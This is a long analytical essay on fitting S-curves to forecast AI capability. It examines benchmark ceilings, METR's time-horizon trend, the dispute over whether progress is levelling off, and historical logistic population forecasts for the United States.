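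SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software-repair tasks from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions because it required a detail the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

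About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the suite, are flawed. If no model could solve any of them, the effective ceiling would be 83.6%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly linked it to a particular version of the software. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of the tasks or their solutions from memory. The effective ceiling therefore rises when answers leak into training data, even if the suite itself doesn't change.

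Uncertainty about the ceiling also affects how a forecaster interprets the recent trend. OpenAI reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its post. With a ceiling of 100%, these scores imply a growth rate of 0.7 a year, which looks like a marked slowdown. With a ceiling of 83.6%, they imply a rate of 2.5 a year.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had more errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350. If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the original suite had an effective ceiling of 58%. That is probably too low, because some errors may have been harmless. A month earlier, a notice in Epoch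 AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* put the share of problems flagged for fatal errors at about a third, which would mean a ceiling near 67%. Under either estimate, a score of 80% was impossible on the original suite, but a fit with the ceiling at 100% would still have predicted a date for reaching it.

Both discoveries came late. SWE-bench Verified was already a cleaned-up suite, since three experts had reviewed each of its 1,699 candidate tasks in 2024. OpenAI's later audit could concentrate on the 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing, and Epoch AI's review used AI assistance. When the best score is 15%, 85% of the tasks are unsolved, and reviewers have to distinguish the impossible ones from the merely difficult ones without a strong model's failures to narrow the search. A forecaster with early scores is therefore likely to have a poorer estimate of the effective ceiling than a later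 forecaster, who needs it less.

Replacing the suite doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, and the best score on its public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that suite in a similar way.

### Six methods and three agent suites

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the cybersecurity suite Cybench and RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning. They had first compared six forecasting methods on past data.

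Two methods fitted a sigmoid directly to the scores, using either the release date or the computing power used for training. The other four first used a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from date or computing power, and then used a sigmoid to predict the score from that measure. The measure was either a model's Elo rating or PC-1, the first principal component of its scores on many tests, which is the single number that captures most of the variation between models.

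For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models with scores on six tests into four roughly equal groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the record scores in the next. They then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical size of miss that counts large misses more heavily.

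| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

A sigmoid fitted directly to release dates, which is close to the simple logit fit, was the second-worst method. Forecasting a general measure of capability first and then converting it to a score reduced the error by a quarter to a third. One likely reason is that the sigmoid linking capability to score could use data from every model, not only the record-holders. But the evidence is thin because few models set records and some test windows lasted only two months. The backtest therefore provides little information about forecasts a year or more ahead.

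For the real forecasts, they chose to predict Elo from release date and then the score from Elo. This method came second in the backtest, but Elo ratings were available for almost every frontier model, while the test scores behind PC-1 and the figures for computing power were often missing. They fixed the ceiling at 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches the expert baseline, has no natural maximum, so they set its ceiling at 1.67, the average of the highest scores its designers thought achievable on each task.

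They also made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning how much effort goes into getting the best performance out of a model. The low-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench used 17 models running in a simple agent program with three tools and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecasts added the best results on public leaderboards, which could be much higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple program and 62.2% in the best public one. RE-Bench had only low-elicitation data, from eight models tested by the evaluation organisation METR.

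| Suite and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Date of reaching 90% (RE-Bench: a score of 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | January 2028 | |
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench, low | 55% | June 2027 | |
| Cybench, high | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

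The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified is the easiest to check. The best score was 80.9% in late February 2026, when OpenAI published its audit, so the forecast of 87% for January was at least six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer before answering. A six-point error over eleven months is respectable, and it is smaller than the typical error in the backtest.

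This result is poor evidence for early fits. The best public score at the time of the forecast was 62.2%, already above the midpoint of a curve with a 100% ceiling. The low-elicitation forecast started from about 33% and would be a better test, but checking it requires running newer models in the same simple program. Checking the 66% forecast for Cybench requires the best public score from January 2026, counted with a comparable number of attempts per task. Checking the RE-Bench forecast requires scores obtained with as little elicitation as METR's. Without those results, only one forecast across the three suites has a clear outcome, and it was fitted from above the midpoint.

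The RE-Bench forecast has an interval of nearly eight years, even though its ceiling was fixed at 1.67. The midpoint of that curve is 0.835, and even the score predicted for January 2026 was below it. The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because Pimpale and colleagues computed them by refitting the curves to 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which varies the scores but not the ceiling. If the effective ceiling of SWE-bench Verified is 83.6%, for example, models will never reach 90%, and resampling could not have shown that.

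### Pooling suites and putting a prior on the ceiling

A forecaster with only half a dozen scores on one suite can also use scores from other suites. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a single capability model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests. In that fit, the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Once that trend is known, the forecaster only has to estimate a new suite's slope and its difficulty, which sets the date of the midpoint.

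Pooling helps most in estimating the growth of capability, which a short series measures badly, and less in estimating the difficulty of a new suite. The paper warns that its newest tests have few high scores, so most of their data lie on the flat part of the sigmoid, and that their estimated difficulties are probably too high. If so, forecasts based on those estimates will put the midpoint too late. An error of 0.1 units in difficulty moves the midpoint by about two months, and a suite one unit above the present frontier reaches its midpoint in 1.5 to 2.2 years, depending on where the growth rate falls within its interval.

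The common trend can also change or fit a particular suite badly. Extrapolating the capability trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, when reasoning models spread. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its general capability, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Similarly, a developer that trains heavily on security tasks could push its scores on a cyber suite above the general trend.

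Recording how hard each task is would also help. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) supports this with a simulation of evaluators whose budgets forced them to drop the hardest tasks. Evaluators who fitted a logistic curve to a model's success at each level of difficulty still noticed promptly that the model had crossed a threshold. Those who relied on a weighted pass rate noticed late and sometimes never. The simulation took the growth of capability as given, so it tested how well evaluators detect crossings, not how well they predict them.

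An informative prior on the ceiling is a compromise between fixing it and leaving it free. Suppose a forecaster considers every ceiling from 80% to 100% equally likely. With A fixed and k at 1.5 a year, the median delay in reaching 80%, relative to a ceiling of 100%, is about five months, with a one-in-four chance of a delay of ten months or more. The delay in reaching 50% is at most about two months. Early scores will hardly change this prior, so its quality depends on other evidence, such as an audit of a random sample of tasks or a record of which tasks human experts have solved.

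Repeated attempts can supply a lower bound on the ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on mathematics solved 9.9% of the problems in a planning test called BoxNet on the first attempt, but 51% at least once in 1,024 attempts. So at least half the problems were solvable. The method works only where lucky guesses are unlikely to pass, and it gives no upper bound.

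### Ceilings estimated during a training run

Some reinforcement learning researchers estimate ceilings from partial curves, apparently with success. In this form of training, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward for correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits a sigmoid to a model's pass rate against the logarithm of the computing power used so far, estimating the ceiling from the data. In its largest run, a fit to the first 50,000 hours of processor time gave a ceiling of 64.5% and closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 hours. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the estimated ceilings differed by at most about two points.

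These fits were late by the standard that matters for a crossing date. The largest run had a fitted midpoint of 10,909 hours, so by 50,000 hours the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain. The smaller runs had a midpoint near 2,500 hours, and the researchers fitted them up to 8,000 hours, after about 90% of the gain. The researchers also had far better data than a forecaster of frontier models has. The fit to the largest run used about 75 measurements, each based on 1,000 problems with 16 attempts per problem. The fitting program also searched only ceilings between 45% and 80%.

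The ceiling of a training run is also not the ceiling of the test. Greater numerical precision in one part of the model raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model reached 71%. Record scores on a capability suite come from many successive runs, each of which may level off higher than the last. Someone who mistook one run's plateau for the suite's limit would predict that scores will cross a given threshold later than they actually do, or never.

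*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, applies a similar curve to agents that work on the same task for hours. Averaged over 134 tasks, the scores from the first 6.5 hours predicted those up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point for all five models. But four families of S-curve fitted the full results almost equally well, with errors between 0.39 and 0.40 points, so the fit gives little reason to prefer one family's ceiling to another's. The curve also fitted worse when the team averaged over fewer tasks.

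Cheng and colleagues derive the sigmoid for reinforcement learning from a theory of how training changes a model's choice of strategy, but it is only a local approximation. They also tested whether curves that were fitted early in training predicted later performance, and found that reliability varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. They fitted these curves to single training runs on a fixed set of problems, where conditions change far less than they do between one frontier model and the next.

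## The dispute over whether AI progress has already begun to level off

The time horizon has no maximum, so anyone who fits an S-curve to it must estimate the ceiling from the data rather than fix it in advance. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted such a curve and put the midpoint of AI progress at 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. Newer models have since far exceeded their curve, but that does not settle whether progress will soon slow.

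### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning research. The shortest, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AI models then attempted each task about eight times.

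For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

P = 1 / (1 + exp(-b(ln h - ln t)))

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because P is 50% when t equals h. This is an S-curve too, but it runs along task length instead of time, and its ceiling is 100% by definition.

The forecast comes from a second step, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against each model's release date, so the fitted horizon grows exponentially. It doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes in April 2025.

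Kwa and colleagues point out that a future artificial general intelligence could have an infinite time horizon if it succeeded more than half the time at tasks of every length. Because the horizon has no fixed maximum, any S-curve fitted to METR's data must estimate its ceiling from that data.

Kwa and colleagues considered a logistic trend but rejected it because horizons showed no sign of levelling off, so they thought it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They kept the exponential because it explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons with two parameters, and they had only 12 frontier models to fit. Straight lines and hyperbolas fitted poorly to horizons measured in hours.

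### A midpoint in June 2025

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani dispute that choice in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, estimating its ceiling from the data. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

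Ge and colleagues say that METR also fitted a sigmoid, and they cite an appendix for the claim that it bent far in the future. The current version of METR's paper gives no fitted date for a bend and says only that nobody can predict one. A fit with a distant midpoint would be evidence that growth will continue for years, but if the data are not enough to date the bend, it could also come soon.

Ge and colleagues make a narrower claim than the early midpoint suggests. They write that they are not offering a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that their aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats both the finding and the caveat.

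The gap between errors of 27 and 340 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the errors are in minutes. Minimising squared error in minutes gives almost all the weight to the models with the longest horizons. The table uses horizons from Kwa and colleagues to show how much a 20% overestimate of a model's horizon adds to the total squared error on each scale.

| Model | Horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in log minutes |
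|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.00004 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 61 | 0.03 |
| o3 | 110 minutes | 484 | 0.03 |

When the curve is fitted in minutes, o3 has 144 times the weight of GPT-4o and about 11 million times the weight of GPT-2. In any early fit with a free ceiling, the location of the bend depends on the last few models, and fitting in minutes increases their influence. The fitted midpoint also fell less than six months before the newest model in the data, close to the date of the analysis, which is where early fits tend to place it.

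Fitting time horizons in minutes has some appeal, because people who worry about what AI can do care most about the newest models, and a slowdown among them can look small on a logarithmic scale. But least squares works best when every point has the same amount of noise, and in minutes the noise varies greatly between models. METR (2026) puts the error bars on a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models. Because this kind of error is proportional to the horizon, it is about the same size for every model in logarithms, but far larger for o3 than for GPT-2 in minutes.

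METR fitted its exponential to log minutes, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minutes and scored both curves in minutes. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they evaluated every curve on the data they used to fit it. Their sigmoid also had an extra parameter.

Part of the exponential's error reflects progress that was faster than it predicted, rather than a slowdown. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay significantly above their long-run trend. That trend reaches a horizon of 167 hours, one month of human work, in mid-2029. Extrapolating back at one doubling every 207 days gives a horizon of about an hour at o3's release date, some 50 minutes below the measured one. An error of that size on one model adds about 170 to a mean squared error over 15 models. The sigmoid could follow the fast rise of 2024 and early 2025 better than the seven-month exponential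 could. An exponential with a shorter doubling time would also have fitted that rise better, but Ge and colleagues did not fit one to the same criterion.

### Base models and reasoning as separate S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for why growth might look exponential until shortly before it ends. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

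h(t) = c B(t) (1 + g R(t))

where B and R are logistic curves with a ceiling of 1, c and g are constants, and R counts only for models with reasoning training. The fit puts the midpoint for base models on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the midpoint for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models had begun to level off, reasoning kept the total growing, and without another breakthrough of similar size the total will level off too.

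They prove a theorem about a simpler version, in which several technologies with equal growth rates and evenly spaced midpoints multiply together. Before the first midpoint, the product grows exponentially at the sum of their growth rates. The rate loses one technology's contribution at each midpoint, and the product flattens after the last one. With two technologies, the growth rate therefore halves after the first midpoint. But METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can accommodate this because reasoning has its own growth rate and begins to contribute only with o1-preview, but this flexibility also makes the model harder to test.

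The June 2026 date is a forecast, since it falls more than six months after the last model in the data. At most seven of the 15 models had reasoning training, so the fit estimates the height and midpoint of the reasoning curve from a few points that all come before its bend. Multiplying two curves also adds parameters that can compensate for one another.

The reported errors favour the two-part sigmoid less clearly than they first seem to, because they reflect how Ge and colleagues fitted the models as well as the shapes of the curves. The two-part sigmoid had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 512 when they replaced the two sigmoids with flexible splines and 2,875 when they replaced them with exponentials. METR's plain exponential had an error of only 340. The plain exponential is a special case of the two-part exponential, in which reasoning contributes nothing, so the two-part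 exponential could have done at least as well. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success and failure on individual tasks but scored them on horizons in minutes.

### What the later horizons refute

The text of *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* does not state the ceiling of the single sigmoid, but it must be twice the curve's value at the midpoint, 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks earlier, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the curve stays within a few minutes of most models, so the ceiling is roughly three to four hours. The figure is approximate because METR's estimates for individual models have changed between versions of its data.

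The next table compares this ceiling with later measurements and with METR's seven-month trend, counted back from mid-2029 as before.

| Anthropic model | METR's estimate | Seven-month trend | Ceiling of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | about 2 h | 3 to 4 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 h | about 2.6 h | 3 to 4 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | at least 16 h | about 3 h | 3 to 4 h |

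METR tested Opus 4.5 on the same suite as the 15 models in the fit and had published its estimate by December 2025, two months before the date on the preprint. That estimate alone does not refute the sigmoid. The lower end of its 95% interval was 1 hour 49 minutes, and METR warned that the true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. A true horizon of 3.5 hours would be compatible with a four-hour ceiling.

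Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. Even if its true horizon were half of METR's estimate of about 12 hours, it would be well above four hours. METR measured it on a newer suite with 228 tasks, but the change of suite cannot explain the gap, because the first version of the new suite's results raised Opus 4.5's horizon only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. A known fault in the fitting cannot explain it either, because METR's estimate already corrects for it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a penalty in the regression had made the success curves slightly too shallow. This inflated the horizons of the best models, because they succeed at most of the shorter tasks and a shallower curve through those successes reaches 50% at a greater task length.

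These measurements refute the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted and the claim that horizons had begun to level off in June 2025. They also refute METR's seven-month exponential as a forecast, since Opus 4.6 had more than four times the horizon it predicted. A faster exponential, based only on models from 2024 and 2025, would have been more accurate. Kwa and colleagues had mentioned this faster trend but had little confidence in it because it was based on seven models.

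The two-part model is little better at predicting the size of the horizons. Ge and colleagues report that its projections are similar to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and level off afterwards. On METR's published trend, the horizon on that date is a little over four hours, which Opus 4.6 had exceeded five months earlier. This does not rule out the broader hypothesis, because a refit could raise the contribution of reasoning and move its midpoint later. It also does not rule out the claim that progress will level off unless researchers find something new. Testing either requires horizons for models released after the summer of 2026, which METR's suite can no longer measure reliably.

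To measure a model's horizon accurately, evaluators need many tasks of about that length that the model completes about half the time. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range that determined the horizons of that year's leading models, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The human times for the longest tasks are also questionable. A statistician who works with METR estimated, in an online discussion of its data, that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. METR now regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

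Wide error bars also limit what a few months of results can show. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models whose abilities obviously differ, although the trend over several years is clear. METR's horizons doubled roughly every three months from o1 to o3, about every five months from o3 to Opus 4.5, and about every two months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Someone looking in December 2025, with only the first two periods available, would have seen growth slow down. Errors of a factor of two could produce swings this large even if the underlying pace had not changed.

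A curve with a much higher ceiling remains compatible with all of the measurements. One example is a logistic curve that passes through 12 hours in early February 2026, with a ceiling of 100 hours and an initial doubling time of 4.3 months. Its midpoint comes in February 2027, and it never reaches a one-month horizon of 167 hours. Two months after Opus 4.6, this curve is at 15.9 hours, while an exponential with the same starting point and initial doubling time is at 16.6 hours. METR could not detect that 40-minute difference even on a suite with plenty of long tasks. The existing suite also runs out of tasks at about 30 hours, so if METR's published horizons stopped rising near that length, readers could not tell whether AI progress had stalled or the suite had run out.

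### Extending the growth without dating the bend

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential ends, but argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) that forecasters tend to place the end at the time they make the forecast. His list of such mistakes begins with the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues, followed by official forecasts for solar power. The third example is from the United Nations, which kept projecting that the decline in countries with falling birth rates would flatten out, while it continued at the same pace.

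Alexander thinks the best remedy is to understand the process. An epidemiologist who knows how many people are susceptible can forecast the end of an outbreak, and an engineer might have worked out the speed at which ramjets reach their limit. AI forecasters understand parts of their subject, such as the cost of data centres, but not how long researchers will keep finding new methods. For a process that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

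The rule follows from an assumption about when the observer arrives. Suppose a trend lasts T years in all and an observer comes across it at a random moment, when it is a years old. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend has at least x years left if a/T is no greater than a/(a + x), so

P(at least x more years) = a / (a + x).

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under the formula, it has a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting another two years. The median remaining life equals the trend's current age, so the median forecast is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the formula's mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

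The argument usefully gives a probability, whereas a free-ceiling fit gives a date that the data cannot support. However, the probability depends heavily on the starting date, and Alexander himself says that people choose 2019 "sort of arbitrarily". The table repeats the calculation from May 2026 for other starting dates.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
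|---|---|---|
| 2010, start of the deep learning era | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, start of METR's data | 7 years | 22% |
| Start of 2024, when growth may have sped up | 2.3 years | 47% |
| September 2024, o1-preview | 1.6 years | 55% |

Alexander's wording supports one of the later dates. He says that a trend's age should be measured from the last time it changed shape, and METR's horizons appear to have changed pace around 2024. If the forecast is that growth will continue at the recent rate, rather than with the older seven-month doubling time, the relevant age is that of the recent rate, and the chance of a change within two years is about one half.

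A change of shape could be a speedup or a slowdown. The change around 2024 made horizons grow faster, and the automation of AI research could do so again. The 22% therefore covers both speeding up and levelling off, and Lindy's Law doesn't show how much of it belongs to each. The two have opposite implications for whether a model will reach a dangerous level of capability.

The assumption of a random arrival is also doubtful, because people ask how long a trend will last when it has become striking enough to attract attention, or when something has made them suspect that it is ending. Few people are as ignorant of AI as the formula requires. Alexander reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect developers to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. A forecaster with good evidence about chips, electricity and investment should use that evidence instead of the formula,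 and Alexander would agree.

Even so, the approach can forecast when a threshold will be crossed without estimating the midpoint. Horizons must double 3.8 times to rise from 12 hours to 167 hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, they would reach 167 hours about 16 months after Opus 4.6, in June 2027. Lindy's Law gives an 86% chance that the trend will still be intact by then if it began in 2019, and a 68% chance if it began in 2024. These probabilities don't cover what happens if the trend breaks, since growth could slow and still cross the threshold later.

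### The exponential is also an assumed shape

Someone who extends an exponential doesn't have to choose a ceiling, but must assume that it is too far away to matter. That is a substantial assumption when the threshold is many doublings above the latest measurement.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested whether the data favor one growth path over another. Moss modeled each AI model as having an ability and each task as having a difficulty, which could vary between tasks of the same length. Moss then fitted four paths for the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a free ceiling. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but they gave very different dates for a one-month horizon.

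| Path of ability | Mean date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never reached | |

Moss fitted these paths to data that ended before Opus 4.6, so the dates are probably too late, but the spread between them is more informative. The interval for the straight line leaves out the possibility that growth levels off. Moss adds that the intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

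A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favour exponential growth or something slightly faster. Moss then refitted the four paths to all the available models, and the paths still scored almost equally. The one finding against a gradual slowdown came from the power law, which could have bent either way, but the data did not support growth slower than exponential. However, the S-curve fitted as well as the others, so the data could not exclude a ceiling a little above the level of early 2026 models.

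The exponential still has practical advantages, since it has fewer parameters than the S-curve and its forecasts for the next doubling or two depend little on the ceiling. For a threshold five or ten doublings away, having fewer parameters does not make the forecast reliable, because the forecast depends on growth nobody has yet observed. In its paper, METR reports an 80% interval only about two years wide for the date AI reaches a one-month horizon, but warns that the calculation leaves out future changes in the trend, which account for most of the real uncertainty.

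### What the hours measure

Participants in the dispute have so far treated hours of human work as the natural scale for AI capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling on that scale represents the same amount of progress. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, using a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall.

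Difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task was therefore not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less progress than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on task families left out of the fit. It predicted success better than their version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures, mainly because it was more accurate for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

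Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. For the strongest models, their success curves nearly coincide with METR's, so their work does not support the June 2025 midpoint. They also calculated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Growth that looks exponential in hours therefore looks nearly linear in estimated ability. The exponential shape depends on the choice of unit as well as the pace of progress, and ability could keep rising steadily without hours continuing to double at a steady rate.

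A future bend in the time horizon would be difficult to interpret, because nobody knows how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons will rise quickly without much improvement in ability. If difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 hours, horizons will appear to level off while models keep improving at the same rate. An S-curve fitted to horizons in hours could then give the wrong midpoint for capability, even if its midpoint for horizons is right.

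Nguyen and Fithian suggest also plotting each new model's chance of success at fixed task lengths, such as 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. They draw these chances on a logit scale against release dates. Success at a fixed length cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster could fit each line with a fixed ceiling. However, the forecast would cover only lengths for which evaluators have enough tasks.

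## What early S-curve fits achieved in population and technology forecasting

Forecasts of AI capability are too recent to have much of a track record. But demographers and market researchers have fitted S-curves for over a century, often to data from before the midpoint, and the outcomes of many of their forecasts are now clear.

### A ceiling of 197 million Americans

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the 13 American censuses from 1790 to 1910. They assumed logistic growth, in which a population in a limited area grows in proportion to both its present size and the area's unused capacity to support more people. They estimated that capacity, the curve's ceiling, from the census counts alone, and in the final version of the curve it was 197.27 million people. The curve's midpoint fell in 1914, four years after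 the last census, which had counted a population at 47% of the ceiling.

The curve forecast the population well for thirty years. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) report in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* that its forecast was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.25% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. They did not know whether the 1940 error was a passing fluctuation, so they also fitted a new curve to all 16 counts. The new curve had a lower ceiling, 184 million, and an earlier midpoint, 1910. The table compares both curves with the census. Its counts from 1950 on come from *U.S. Population Data* and include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.

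| Year | Curve of 1920 (millions) | Refit of 1940 (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | fitted | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | fitted | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | fitted | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

Both curves underestimated the population from 1950 onwards. The population passed 197 million in the 1960s, and by 2000 it was 52% above the first curve's forecast. The refit was less accurate at every later census, although it used 30 more years of data and the latest count in that data was 71% of the refit's ceiling.

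Davis reported in *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s* (1960) that during the 1940s more Americans married, they married younger, and births rose unexpectedly. Davis also plotted other projections published between 1920 and 1946, and Pearl and Reed were not the only forecasters to miss the upsurge. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the faster growth to the United States being an open system, unlike the world population.

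Pearl and Reed made their long-range forecast conditional on "no cataclysmic alteration of circumstances" (reprinted in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). By 1940, Pearl and colleagues had specified that this included serious changes in economic or social conditions. Nobody can tell in advance which social changes will count, so the exception can excuse almost any failed forecast.

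The statistician Udny Yule proposed a sharper test in a 1925 address, which Shulman also reprints. On a logistic curve the percentage growth rate falls continuously, so a population whose percentage growth rises steadily cannot be following a single logistic curve. The 1920 curve implied growth of 11% in the 1930s and 9% in the 1940s, but the population grew by 7% and then by about 15%. The two errors largely cancelled, so the 1950 forecast was within 2% of the count even though growth had already stopped following the logistic pattern.

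*U.S. Population Data* fits a later logistic curve to the censuses from 1790 to 2000, with a ceiling of 442.5 million and a midpoint in the mid-1970s. The curve gives a population of 7.8 million for 1790, twice the actual count. A single logistic can follow the recent censuses only by missing the early ones.

### The same method at earlier censuses

The 1920 curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, which were 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million. Applying the formula for three equally spaced scores to the reciprocals of these counts therefore gives the same ceiling as the curve, 197.27 million. Repeating the calculation with earlier censuses shows what Pearl and Reed's method would have predicted decades sooner. Each row of the table uses the count of 1790, the latest count and the one midway between them. The last two columns give the dates when the fitted curve crosses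 100 million and 180 million people.

| Latest census used | Population (millions) | Fitted ceiling (millions) | Reaches 100 million | Reaches 180 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 12.9 | 79 | never | never |
| 1850 | 23.2 | 431 | 1905 | 1933 |
| 1870 | 38.6 | 223 | 1914 | 1967 |
| 1890 | 62.9 | 251 | 1912 | 1956 |
| 1910 | 92.0 | 197 | 1915 | 1989 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 188 | already passed | 2009 |
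| Actual date | | | about 1916 | 1960 |

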